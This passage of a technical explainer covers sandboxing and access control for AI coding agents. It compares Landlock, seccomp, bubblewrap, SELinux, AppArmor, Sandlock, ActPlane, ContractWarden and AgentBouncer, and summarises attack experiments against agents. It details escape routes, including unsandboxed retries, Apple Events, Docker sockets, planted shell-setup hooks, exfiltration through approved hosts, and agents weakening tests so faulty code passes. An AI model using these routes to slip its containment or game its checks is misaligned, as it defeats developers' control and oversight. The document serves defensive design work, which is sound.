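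Staging covers only effects on files. If a test file starts "deploy" and the program reaches the live servers, discarding the staged changes won't undo the release. Once the changes are committed, trusted programs can use whatever the agent wrote, so a reviewer needs to look especially closely at hooks, build files and settings, even when the changes to them are small.

### When the agent must run its own code

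Full write-execute separation conflicts with the purpose of a coding agent. The developer wants the agent to edit the tests and run them, so the test files have to be in both W, the set of files the agent may write, and X, the set it may run. The program under test has to be in both sets too, because the agent edits it and the tests run it. A non-executable workspace combined with a strict interpreter check would protect the machine but prevent the agent from doing its main task.

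Allowing only the test runner to use these files doesn't solve the problem, because a single test file can contain any Python program. Reducing the number of files the agent can both write and run from a thousand to one makes accidents less likely, but it puts no firm limit on what a determined attacker can do.

Someone could review each file and then move it to a place where the agent can run it but can't write to it. This works for files that change rarely, such as a release script or a Git hook. It is much less practical for tests, because the agent typically edits the code and runs the tests many times before it finishes. A reviewer would have to approve every round and would probably start approving without reading.

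Separating what an agent can write from what it can run is still practical for other files and other agents. A coding agent rarely needs to edit its own permission settings or the hooks that run with the developer's rights, so these can stay read-only. An agent that only writes reports or sorts documents may never need to run anything it writes, so an administrator could enforce full separation with a non-executable workspace and interpreters that apply the same restriction to scripts.

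The remaining choice is to confine the code that a coding agent has to write and run. The kernel documentation exempts JavaScript engines in web browsers from the interpreter check because a sandbox should already keep their scripts from harming the user's system. The developer can likewise let the agent run any test it writes, as long as the resulting processes can't run "deploy", read the servers' access key or connect to the live servers.

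## What does a sandbox limit, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox limits what a process can reach, whichever program it runs. A program needs the servers' access key and a connection to the servers to publish anything, so a sandbox can prevent this by withholding either one. The developer then doesn't have to predict every command that might lead to "deploy".

The kernel applies these limits each time a process tries to open a file or make a connection, so they cover helper scripts and tampered build steps too.

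A harness can also let sandboxed commands run without asking the user about each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, though it doesn't explain how Anthropic measured the change.

Most sandboxes for agents combine several of these mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it limits | How it covers child processes |
|---|---|---|
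| Linux namespaces | Which files, processes and networks exist for a process | They start in the parent's namespaces |
| Landlock (Linux) | Reading, writing and executing files, and use of network ports | They inherit the rules and can only add stricter ones |
| seccomp filter (Linux) | Which system calls a process may make | They inherit the filter |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, network connections and system services | They inherit the restrictions |
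| Container | Whatever its namespaces and filters limit | They run in the same container |
| Virtual machine | Everything outside the virtual machine | They run on the same guest system |

### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one part of the system, such as the file tree or the network. Claude Code and Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, use a tool called bubblewrap to set up namespaces on Linux. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page, bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree that is invisible from the host. Whoever launches a command in the sandbox then adds the files and directories it needs, and anything left out has no path there.

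Bubblewrap can also run the command in a new network namespace with no connection to the outside. This prevents even programs that ignore proxy settings from opening outside connections, which they could do in OpenAI's first Windows design.

The bubblewrap README describes the program as a tool for building sandboxes, not a finished sandbox with its own policy. Two products that use bubblewrap can therefore protect very different things.

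An ordinary user normally needs a user namespace to set up the sandbox, and attackers have exploited that kernel feature. Ubuntu restricts user namespaces, so some users have to install a security profile for bubblewrap first. An older version of bubblewrap didn't need user namespaces because it ran as root through the set-user-ID bit. Zed's *Sandboxing* documentation says that Zed refuses to use that version because a root program would be acting on arguments the model had partly influenced.

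### Landlock and its execute right

Landlock lets any Linux process restrict itself without administrator rights. A launcher can apply the rules to itself and then start the agent's command, which inherits them. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the launcher first lists the kinds of access it will control. The kernel then refuses all access of those kinds, except where a rule allows it for a particular file or directory.

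Landlock treats reading, writing and executing as separate rights. A launcher can therefore let the agent read and write files in the workspace but not execute them there, which has much the same effect as a non-executable mount. Landlock can't stop the agent from using chmod to mark a file as executable, but the kernel runs a file only if both the ordinary permissions and Landlock allow it. Landlock also stops a process from moving a file to a directory where the process would have more rights over it.

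The gap for interpreters remains, since Python needs only the right to read a script.

It is also awkward to forbid a single program with Landlock. A rule for a directory covers everything beneath it, and no other rule can make an exception for one file. If "deploy" is in the same directory as Python, the launcher has to allow the permitted programs one by one. It is easier to keep "deploy" in its own directory and grant no execute right there.

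Once a process has restricted itself, neither it nor its descendants can remove the rules. They can add further sets of rules, up to 16 in all, and an action can go ahead only if every set allows it. An unprivileged process must set no_new_privs before it can restrict itself.

Landlock's available restrictions depend on the kernel version. In March 2026, Salaün's documentation covered files, TCP ports and some communication between processes. By October it also covered UDP ports, the use of namespaces, and the separate powers that make up root's authority in Linux. The network rules still specify only ports, so they can't distinguish the test server from the live servers if both use the same port. The file rules don't apply to files that were already open when the restrictions began, so a launcher has to close any that the agent shouldn't have.

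### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Landlock controls access to objects such as files, while seccomp filters control which system calls a process may make. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM* sets out this division as a design principle. A seccomp filter can block calls that ordinary programs rarely need, which leaves an attacker fewer parts of the kernel to probe for bugs.

A seccomp filter can't enforce the rule about "deploy". When a process calls execve, it passes the memory address where the program's path is stored, and the filter gets only that address. The filter could block execve altogether, but then the agent couldn't start any programs.

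The kernel can instead pause a chosen call and pass it to another process, called a supervisor. The supervisor can look up the path, but another thread may change the path before the kernel carries out the call. Sandlock, described below, is largely an attempt to use supervisors without this weakness.

### Seatbelt and requests to other processes

On macOS, Claude Code and Zed use Apple's built-in Seatbelt sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that its sandbox runtime, a package for confining whole programs, checks the rules about protected files on macOS whenever a process tries to write. The rules also cover a Git repository that the agent creates partway through a session. On Linux, where the runtime uses bubblewrap, it builds its list of protected files at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks and settings of a repository created later.

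A sandbox restricts a process and its descendants, but the process can also send a request to a program outside the sandbox to start another program. The new program is a child of the outside program, so it has none of the sandbox's restrictions. On macOS, the system services LaunchServices and launchd can start programs this way. Zed prevents this by letting sandboxed commands contact only the system services that development tools need.

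Claude Code blocks a similar route by refusing Apple Events, the messages that macOS applications use to control one another. A user can allow them so that certain tools work, but Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

On Linux, programs often make such requests through Unix sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. A command that can reach the socket for Docker, a widely used container system, effectively has access to the whole host. Zed blocks sandboxed commands from opening Unix sockets, while Claude Code on Linux does so only with an optional seccomp filter.

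### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a file tree with the namespaces and filters that confine the processes using it. Those processes still run on the host's kernel. The agent can also access anything the developer mounts in the container, such as the repository.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the virtualisation layer to reach the host. Anthropic describes virtual machines as the strongest separation available and recommends them when a security policy requires separate kernels. They take more work to set up, and starting one for every short command would cause a noticeable delay. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives rough startup times of 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, and 300 milliseconds for Docker without root.

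### How Sandlock divides the decisions

Sandlock is an open-source Linux sandbox for agents that start many short commands on a developer's own machine. It needs no root access, container image or namespaces. Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules for the decisions it can make before a program starts, and a supervisor makes the remaining decisions as they arise.

| Decision | When Sandlock makes it | What enforces it |
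|---|---|---|
| Which paths the program may read or write | Before the program starts | Landlock |
| Which TCP ports it may use, if no rule names a host | Before the program starts | Landlock |
| Which system calls are always forbidden | Before the program starts | seccomp filter |
| Which hosts it may contact | When it tries to connect or send data | Supervisor |
| Which web addresses and request types it may use | When it sends the request | Local proxy |
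| How to respond to a command's arguments | At execve | Supervisor, using the developer's code |
| Which file changes to hold for review | When the program changes a file | Supervisor |

The program can't start until the supervisor is ready. When the program tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address from the program's memory, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. The kernel never rereads the original address, so changing it after the check has no effect.

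The supervisor can't call execve on another process's behalf. If the developer's code needs to inspect the call's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them. It refuses the call if it can't freeze them all, and it refuses any other operation it can't check reliably. Sandlock won't start on a kernel whose version of Landlock is too old.

The developer's code can tighten the rules while a program runs. For example, installing packages needs the network but running the tests may not, so the code could cut off the network when the test runner starts. But Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to contain it, since an attacker can rename or rewrite the program. If the agent started the tests in a way the code didn't recognise, the network would stay on. Running the installation and the tests in separate sandboxes avoids this problem.

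Sandlock can also connect several sandboxes in a pipeline, each with its own limits. One stage might read private data without network access and pass only its output to a stage that has network access. The pipeline doesn't check the data passed between stages, so a compromised first stage could still put secrets in its output.

Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of extra startup time with Sandlock on a six-core workstation. Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. Redis, a database server, handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

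These Redis figures apply to the fixed rules, which the kernel enforces without the supervisor. When the supervisor had to handle each message, the median time for a small exchange between two local programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That increase is trivial compared with the time for a call to a language model, which is at least a tenth of a second. For a coding agent, it matters more how much a large build slows down when the supervisor has to capture every file change, but the paper doesn't report this.

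There is less evidence on security. Sandlock passed all ten checks, which covered actions such as reading a forbidden file, contacting an unlisted host and starting too many processes, but none was a serious attempt to escape. Python, Node, make and the test runner pytest all worked without modification once they had access to their temporary directories.

### What the Claude Code and Zed sandboxes cover

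Sandlock can wrap any command that a harness starts. The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Zed have similar defaults, but each covers only some of its product's tools.

| | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Shell commands and everything they start | Terminal commands, plus host limits on the web-fetching tool |
| Outside it | File and web tools, hooks and local tool servers | Other tools, language servers, extensions and the user's own terminal |
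| Default reading | Nearly the whole computer | Most of the filesystem |
| Default writing | The working directory and a temporary directory, except protected settings | Open projects and a temporary directory, except Git's own files |
| Default network | No hosts until someone approves them | No hosts until someone approves them |
| If the sandbox can't start | Commands run without it, unless a setting forbids this | On Linux, commands may run without it, with a warning |

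Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Zed's sandbox covers only Zed's own agent, not other agents running in the editor. Neither product can sandbox native Windows commands.

The two products also protect Git differently. Claude Code blocks writes to a repository's hooks and configuration but allows the changes needed to commit. Zed makes all of Git's files read-only to sandboxed commands, and the user can't grant an exception. Zed's rule protects more, but the agent has to leave the sandbox to commit.

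In Claude Code, permission rules govern the tools that run outside the sandbox, such as the built-in Read tool. For example, a developer may keep an access key for the live servers in a file. By default, a sandboxed command can read that file. If the developer blocks the file in the sandbox settings, shell commands can no longer read it, but the Read tool still can. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

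Denying the file in the permission rules is safer, because Claude Code applies those denials to the Read tool and also adds them to the sandbox. No sandbox can keep the key private once the Read tool has read it, because the harness sends what Claude reads to the model's provider.

Some shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may retry the command outside. The user usually has to approve the retry, but not if a permission rule already allows the command. Suppose the developer has allowed the command that runs the tests. If the tests fail because the sandbox blocked something, Claude could rerun them with the developer's full access and without a prompt. A tampered test could then start "deploy". An "allow" rule in Codex can similarly remove the protection of its sandbox.

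A developer can turn off these retries and make Claude Code refuse to start without a working sandbox. Commands the user has exempted still run outside the sandbox.

The developer can also confine the file tools, hooks and local tool servers by running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic recommends one of these for unattended work because the shell sandbox alone leaves too much unconfined. But Claude Code needs more access than a test command does. It must reach the model's provider and write to its own settings directory, so the developer has to protect individual files in that directory. Otherwise the agent could add a hook that runs unconfined the next time Claude Code starts outside the boundary.

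### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If a sandbox restricts writing but not the network, a tampered test can read the access key and use it to contact the live servers, or send it to an attacker to use later. The limits on writing don't prevent this because no file outside the workspace changes. Blocking access to the key would prevent it, but the test could still send out any other private file it can read.

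Now suppose the sandbox restricts network access but not file writes. The test can't reach the servers itself, but it can add a "deploy" call to the file that sets up the developer's shell. The next time the developer opens a terminal, the call runs outside the sandbox with full network access. The test could also rewrite the harness's settings to give later commands more access.

Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic advises doing so only for work the user trusts not to extend its own access.

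Claude Code can also let a sandboxed command, such as a test, use a key without being able to copy it. The command gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key in requests to approved hosts. This wouldn't stop "deploy" if the live servers were approved hosts, because the proxy would supply the key for any request to them.

### Restricted commands compared with a container

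*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three of OpenClaw's built-in controls: an allowlist of six read-only commands, disabling the shell entirely, and running the agent's tools in a Docker container. It tested them against nine variants of an attack designed to change the agent's configuration, run a planted command and spread to other agents. It ran five trials of each variant on each of four models (Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5).

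The researchers reported the allowlist and the disabled shell as one condition because every planted command was outside the allowlist. The table shows how often each stage of the attack succeeded.

| Stage | No control | Allowlist or disabled shell | Container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the configuration | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Running the planted command | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Spreading to other agents | 76% | 70% | 0% |
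| All three stages | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped only the second stage. The restrictions didn't affect OpenClaw's separate tool for writing files, so the agent could still change its own configuration. The zero in the bottom row is misleading because an attack counted as a complete success only if all three stages worked.

Even the zero success rate for planted commands may not hold more widely. The paper counts one of the three payloads as blocked in this test because it used a shell command, but elsewhere describes that payload as able to get around shell restrictions. It might have worked through OpenClaw's web tool.

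The container stopped all three stages because the file-writing tool ran inside it too. Changes to the configuration stayed in the container, and OpenClaw discarded them at the end of the session. This result follows from the design, so the trials mainly confirmed that the researchers had set up the container correctly.

The result therefore supports sandboxing every tool that can write files. A sandbox for shell commands alone would have restricted OpenClaw's file-writing tool no more than the allowlist did. The container also didn't protect the files inside it, and the experiment didn't test attacks that succeed within one session.

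### Misuse inside the boundary

An agent in a sandbox can still do anything the sandbox allows. It can delete the source files it is meant to edit, or weaken a test so that faulty code passes. It can also leave files in the workspace that other programs later run outside the sandbox.

Every process in a sandbox or container uses the host's kernel, so a kernel bug may also let one escape. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from the attacks Sandlock is meant to stop, and recommend small virtual machines for hostile code on machines shared by several customers. For a developer working alone, the exceptions described above are probably a more common problem, because using them doesn't require a bug.

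Limiting network access to approved hosts also leaves gaps. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the host a program requests but can't read the encrypted traffic that follows. If the developer approves a large site such as GitHub, the agent can send private files to any account there. A program may also be able to give the proxy an approved name but reach a different server behind the same hosting service.

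The developer's rule about publishing could fail this way even if no one runs "deploy". Many teams publish automatically whenever someone pushes a commit to the main branch. If the agent can reach the Git server and use the developer's credentials, it can publish with an ordinary push. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code reduces this risk with a proxy that keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to a push only after checking that it goes to the configured branch.

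## Can a rule depend on which program is acting, or for what task?

A sandbox gives every process inside it the same limits. If a developer wants the release tool, but not the test runner, to reach the live servers, each needs its own sandbox. Type enforcement can instead give each program its own rights, even when they all run under one account.

### Domains and types

Boebert and Kain designed type enforcement for the Secure Ada Target, a high-security computer that Honeywell was developing, and described it in a 1985 paper. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

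Every process belonged to a domain, and every file had a type. One table specified what processes in each domain could do to files of each type. A second table specified which domains a process could move to by starting another program. The machine also checked security levels and each file's access control list. Each check could only remove rights, so the first table never gave a process more access than the other checks allowed.

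The paper's main example is printing classified documents, where every page must show its classification at the top and bottom. This table combines the example's two tables.

| Domain | Unlabelled data | Labelled data | Other domain it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| User programs | read, write | none | Labeller |
| Labeller | read | read, write | Printer driver |
| Printer driver | none | read | none |

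Even a hostile user program can't print an unlabelled page, because its only route to the printer goes through the labeller. Anyone can confirm this from the table, which lets only the labeller write labelled data and lets the printer driver read nothing else. Someone still has to check that the labeller works correctly, but Boebert and Kain point out that earlier proofs had often shown only that, and not that data had to pass through the labeller.

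Releases could work the same way. The agent would write unapproved versions, only the developer's approval tool could write approved ones, and "deploy" could read only the approved ones.

### SELinux and a table for "deploy"

SELinux brings type enforcement to Linux. The kernel labels each process and file and refuses any access that no rule allows. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* uses the password program as an example. Users must be able to change their own passwords but not to edit the file that stores everyone's password data. When a user starts the password program, the process moves into a domain that can write to this file. Processes outside the authorised domains can't write to it, even if they run as root.

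According to Gentoo Wiki's *How does a process get into a certain context*, a process can change domain only if its current domain has the right to execute the file, the policy marks that file as an entry point to the new domain, and the policy allows the move between the two domains.

An administrator could treat "deploy" like the password program. In this table, "start" means that the new program runs in a different domain.

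| Domain | Source and test files | Test runner | "deploy" | Servers' access key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's shell | read, write | start in Tests | none | none |
| Tests | read, write | execute | none | none |
| Developer's shell | read, write | start in Tests | start in Publishing | none |
| Publishing | read | none | read, execute | read |

The tests can run, but nothing they start can leave the Tests domain. If a tampered test calls "deploy", directly or through any number of helper scripts, the kernel blocks the call. The developer can publish, but only "deploy" can read the access key.

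The table also helps when the developer runs the agent's tests from a personal terminal, because the test runner moves into the Tests domain no matter who starts it. But the developer has to use the marked test runner, because a test file run directly with Python would stay in the developer's domain.

A real policy would need many more entries, for libraries, temporary files and the network. The administrator would also have to stop the agent from changing file labels, and make the harness start its shell in the agent's domain. The table passes Roy's test that an agent must not gain a permission by starting the permitted program, but only because this agent never needs to start "deploy", whereas Roy's agent needs to start the compiler.

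Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995), in *A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype*, warned that such tables quickly become too complex to manage. They wrote a policy language to replace the tables and assigned types to whole directories at once. Their prototype ran existing programs unchanged and could automatically move a program into its proper domain when another program started it.

### AppArmor profiles

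AppArmor, another Linux system for mandatory access control, usually identifies a program by its path. Each confined program has a profile that lists what it may do. A rule that permits starting another program also determines which profile the new program gets.

| Execute rule | Limits on the program it starts |
|---|---|
| Inherit | The same profile as its parent |
| Discrete profile | Its own profile, and it can't start without one |
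| Subprofile | A profile defined inside its parent's |
| Unconfined | None |
| Deny | It can't start |

For the coding agent, Python and the test runner could inherit the agent's AppArmor profile. Novell's *File Permission Access Modes*, an older manual, explains that inheritance prevents the profile change that normally happens when a program starts. The profile wouldn't need a rule about "deploy", since AppArmor refuses whatever a profile doesn't list, but an explicit denial would keep "deploy" blocked even if a broader rule allowed the whole directory.

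A single rule that lets the agent start an interpreter unconfined can undo this, because a helper script run that way escapes every limit in the profile. According to AppArmor's manual, a profile with an ordinary unconfined rule "provides negligible security". A program with its own profile may still be open to influence, because some rules let it keep environment variables that make it load extra code. AppArmor has a variant of each of these rules that clears such variables first.

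### ActPlane's labels and conditions

Domains and types don't record what has already happened, so they can't directly express a rule such as "run the tests before committing". In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 1,361 rules in the coding-agent instruction files of 64 popular software projects, and judged that an operating system could enforce 607 of them. About 16% of all the rules depended on the order of events or the source of some data, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule.

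Many rules also leave out details that a kernel would need, such as which command "Run the full test suite" refers to. Zheng and colleagues therefore let an agent that has read the project write the precise rules. ActPlane then compiles these rules so that the kernel can check them using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel.

An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, so ActPlane lets a user or administrator load rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself and its child processes, but it can't remove or loosen those rules.

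A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses an action before it happens, "kill" ends the process after the action, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. A rule can also include a reason, which the agent receives along with the error.

ActPlane follows the agent's activity by attaching labels to processes, files and network connections. A child process receives its parent's labels and keeps them when it starts a new program. A process that reads a labelled file also takes on the file's label and passes it to any file it then writes. Ordinary processes can't remove a label.

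The developer could block "deploy" for every process with the agent's label, including a tampered test and any scripts it runs. ActPlane can also make exceptions based on process lineage, for example by allowing "deploy" only if the release tool is one of its ancestors. But the agent could then start the release tool itself, unless another rule prevented that. A timing condition could allow a release only if the tests have passed since the last change to the source code. This would catch an agent that forgot to run the tests, but an agent that can edit the tests can also make them pass.

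Rules about starting programs match names, so a rewritten version of "deploy" under another name would get past them. ActPlane could still apply a separate rule to the rewritten program's network connections.

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules and created 190 short recordings of agent work. In 114 of them, the agent broke a rule, either by running the forbidden command directly or by putting it in a script or hiding it behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Three defences that check only tool calls detected 34% to 40% overall and almost none of the hidden ones.

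Overall, a language model judged that ActPlane handled 75.8% of the recordings correctly, compared with 45% to 49% for those three defences. This measure is generous, because a violation could count as handled if the agent received a message and tried to comply, even if the forbidden action had already happened. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 recordings in which the agent broke no rule.

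ActPlane detected almost as many violations without explanations as with them, but the agent then complied after only 31% of detections, compared with 98% when it received an explanation.

In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, a model wrote rules from each task's description before the agent began. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. In most of the other 28, the harm was in a message or a file's contents, or occurred inside a separate service, and ActPlane had no suitable check for it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

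With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule was triggered in these tests, so they measured only the slowdown from checking the rules.

### ContractWarden and the developer's consent

In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a person sets the limits for each task. The person keeps a list of files and directories that need protection. For each new task, a model suggests one of three settings for every item, and the person makes the final choice.

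- "Allow" adds no restriction.
- "Deny" blocks access.
- "No egress" lets the task read and use the item, but any process that does so loses access to the network.

ContractWarden creates the task's first process but pauses it before the task's own code can run. A privileged service then installs the contract in the kernel, attaches it to that process and checks the result. The task's code can run only after this succeeds. Without the pause, the task might do something harmful before its limits were in place.

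The "no egress" restriction spreads to child processes and to any process that receives data through a supported file, pipe or local socket. The kernel checks attempts to send data as well as to connect, so a program can't open a connection, read a secret and then send the secret through that connection.

ContractWarden has no separate rule about which programs may start, but it can still enforce the developer's policy by controlling when the agent can use the access key. The contract for fixing a test would deny access to the key and the contract for a release would allow it, so the same agent could publish only during the release.

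A "no egress" restriction on Roy's protected source files would let the compiler read them but not send them anywhere, and it would address Roy's requirement to limit what the compiler can return. But if the harness runs inside the task, it would inherit the restriction when it received the compiler's error messages, and it could no longer contact the model's provider.

Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties of ContractWarden 30 times each, and it passed all 570 runs. The tests covered individual mechanisms, such as whether a restriction passes through a pipe, without a live agent or an attacker trying to find a way out. Cui and colleagues also didn't study how well people choose the settings, which matters because a file that someone forgets to list has no protection.

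On programs that did little except open, read and close files, ContractWarden added 12% to 13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. ActPlane added 33% to 61% in the virtual machine and 137% to 179% on the physical one. These figures are much higher than those from ActPlane's own tests because the workload is so different. They are closer to a worst case than to the delay a developer would notice.

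### AgentBouncer's judgement of each system call

Some actions are reasonable in one task and suspicious in another. An agent may need to edit the user's shell configuration file if the user asks it to change the program search path, but it has no reason to do so while updating a README. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to decide such cases while a tool is running.

AgentBouncer uses seccomp to pause system calls that involve files, networks, processes or starting programs. It then looks for an answer in this order:

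1. If the model has already decided the same request during this session, AgentBouncer reuses the decision.
2. If a preset profile covers the request, AgentBouncer follows the profile.
3. If the model has approved a whole directory for this kind of access, AgentBouncer allows the request.
4. Otherwise, it asks the model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the specific request. It doesn't receive the output of earlier tools, which could contain planted instructions. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request even if the task needs it, and allow a clearly safe one even if the purpose is unclear. For requests between these extremes, the less necessary the request seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe.

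A refused request fails with an ordinary permission error, and the rest of the tool can continue. The agent receives a note about the refusal. For network requests, a proxy decrypts web traffic so that the arbiter can check the full address and contents, because the system call alone would show only a numerical address and a port.

All 60 rules in the preset profile allow something. One allows any program in the standard system directory to start. If the administrator had installed "deploy" there, AgentBouncer would let it start without asking the arbiter, though the arbiter could still refuse requests from "deploy" to the live servers. The developer can prevent this by adding a rule that denies "deploy", because rules that deny override rules that allow in the profile.

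### What AgentBouncer stopped and the other defences missed

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting system files, with four attack methods to produce 340 attacks. Some attacks put instructions in the task description, and some gave the agent a tool with a hidden function. Others planted a script on the machine and told the agent to run it. The rest altered the repository so that running the tests or importing the project triggered the attack, much like the tampered test that calls "deploy".

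During each attack, the agent was also trying to fix a real software bug. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was both the agent and the arbiter. The table compares AgentBouncer with five other defences. The last two columns come from 85 tasks without an attack.

| Defence | What it checks | All attacks that succeeded | Repository attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed |
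|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 100% | 71.5% | – |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The first prompt | 84.1% | 98.8% | 75.3% | – |
| Drift | Whether tool calls fit a plan | 83.5% | 100% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 42.4% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 20.0% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each tool call, using a safety model | 11.5% | 17.6% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
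| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 7.1% | 72.9% | 0.3% |

AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. The agent solved 72.94% of the tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, a difference of about one task in 85, which could easily be due to chance.

LlamaGuard-Prompt and Drift missed nearly all the repository attacks because neither the prompt nor the command that ran the tests looked unusual. Drift treated running a planted script as part of its plan because the task description called for it. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped most attacks only because it blocked so many tool calls that the agent could hardly work.

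AgentSpec stopped most repository attacks with a rule against running Python at all. That rule also prevented the agent from testing its changes. Attacks hidden in supplied tools still succeeded 89% of the time, because the harmful command didn't appear in the tool call.

AgentSentinel observed what the tools were doing, but it killed the process only after the event, and in 24 attacks the full damage had already happened by then. It also couldn't read the contents of network requests, and it judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with two for the arbiter.

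The 36 attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer mostly involved actions that weren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. In five cases, the arbiter allowed a program to add malicious code to the shell's setup file because its input identified the file to be changed but didn't include the new text. Attacks that also planted an excuse in the task description succeeded 14% of the time, twice as often as the others.

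Reusing decisions caused two of the failures. In one, the arbiter allowed a harmless read and extended its approval to a large system directory, which also contained the file the attacker wanted. A similar problem could arise if the agent changed a script after the arbiter approved it. AgentBouncer would let the new version start, but any new kind of file access or network request would still need approval.

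AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model fees to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. AgentSentinel added about 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost. AgentBouncer was faster and cheaper because the profile and stored decisions handled all but an average of 7.8 of the roughly 28,000 decisions per task, and only those 7.8 went to the arbiter. Sending every decision to the arbiter would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours.

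These results come from one agent and a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who knew about AgentBouncer could write instructions aimed at the arbiter, or split a harmful action into steps that each look harmless. Joos and Pradel don't explain how AgentBouncer prevents a program from changing a path after the check, which is the weakness in seccomp supervisors that Sandlock was built to avoid. They recommend using AgentBouncer alongside least privilege because it offers no formal guarantee.

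### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

When Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and refused everything outside the preset profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of the tasks. This makes fixed rules look worse than they are, because the profile didn't let the agent write to the repository, which any sensible policy for a coding agent would allow. A fairer comparison would use rules written for the job, and Joos and Pradel accept that these may be enough when the work follows a known pattern.

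Administrators can check fixed rules in advance. The manual page *sepolicy-transition(8)* describes a tool that lists every path by which a process could move from one SELinux domain to another. An administrator could use it to confirm that no path leads from the agent's shell to the Publishing domain. No comparable tool can list everything the arbiter might allow. AgentBouncer records a one-sentence reason for each of the arbiter's decisions, but the developer can read it only after the decision is made.

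The drawback is that somebody has to write the rules before the problem arises. On most machines, only an administrator can install an SELinux policy or an AppArmor profile, and ActPlane and ContractWarden also need a privileged process to load their limits. The arbiter can handle a file or program that nobody anticipated, but it may decide wrongly, and a well-written excuse makes that more likely.

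The developer knows about "deploy" and its access key before the agent starts, so a fixed rule is better for both. Each attack could change what customers receive, so letting through even one in ten would be too many. A model's judgement is more useful for files like the shell's setup file, where the right decision depends on the task. The two can be combined, as the checks in the Secure Ada Target were, so that the arbiter can refuse actions the fixed rules allow but can never override their refusals.

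## Who should decide about programs that no rule covers?

A rule about programs can allow a command, refuse it, or refer it to a person or model to decide on the spot. Referral matters most for programs that nobody considered in advance, such as a script that came with the repository. The developer usually decides through an approval prompt, but some harnesses now send the command to a second language model instead, much as AgentBouncer does for system calls.

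### What an approval prompt shows

In Anthropic's example for Claude Code, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a few possible answers. It doesn't include the test files, so the user can't tell from the prompt whether one has been tampered with.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. Most prompts showed only a raw command on one line. Some products also showed the exact changes to a file or a plan for the whole task, but those prompts were much less common.

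In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing information matters. They built 102 tasks in which a routine command started a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A language model that read the whole conversation before approving commands blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

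Caper runs each command in a container without network access before asking the model for a decision. It then gives the model a short report on the files changed and the connections attempted, and restores the container if the model refuses. With this report, the same model blocked only 1.0% of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. The experiment didn't involve human approvers, but a person who sees only the command also lacks the information in the report. A program could still be harmless during Caper's run and do harm later.

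### Approving once, for a session or for good

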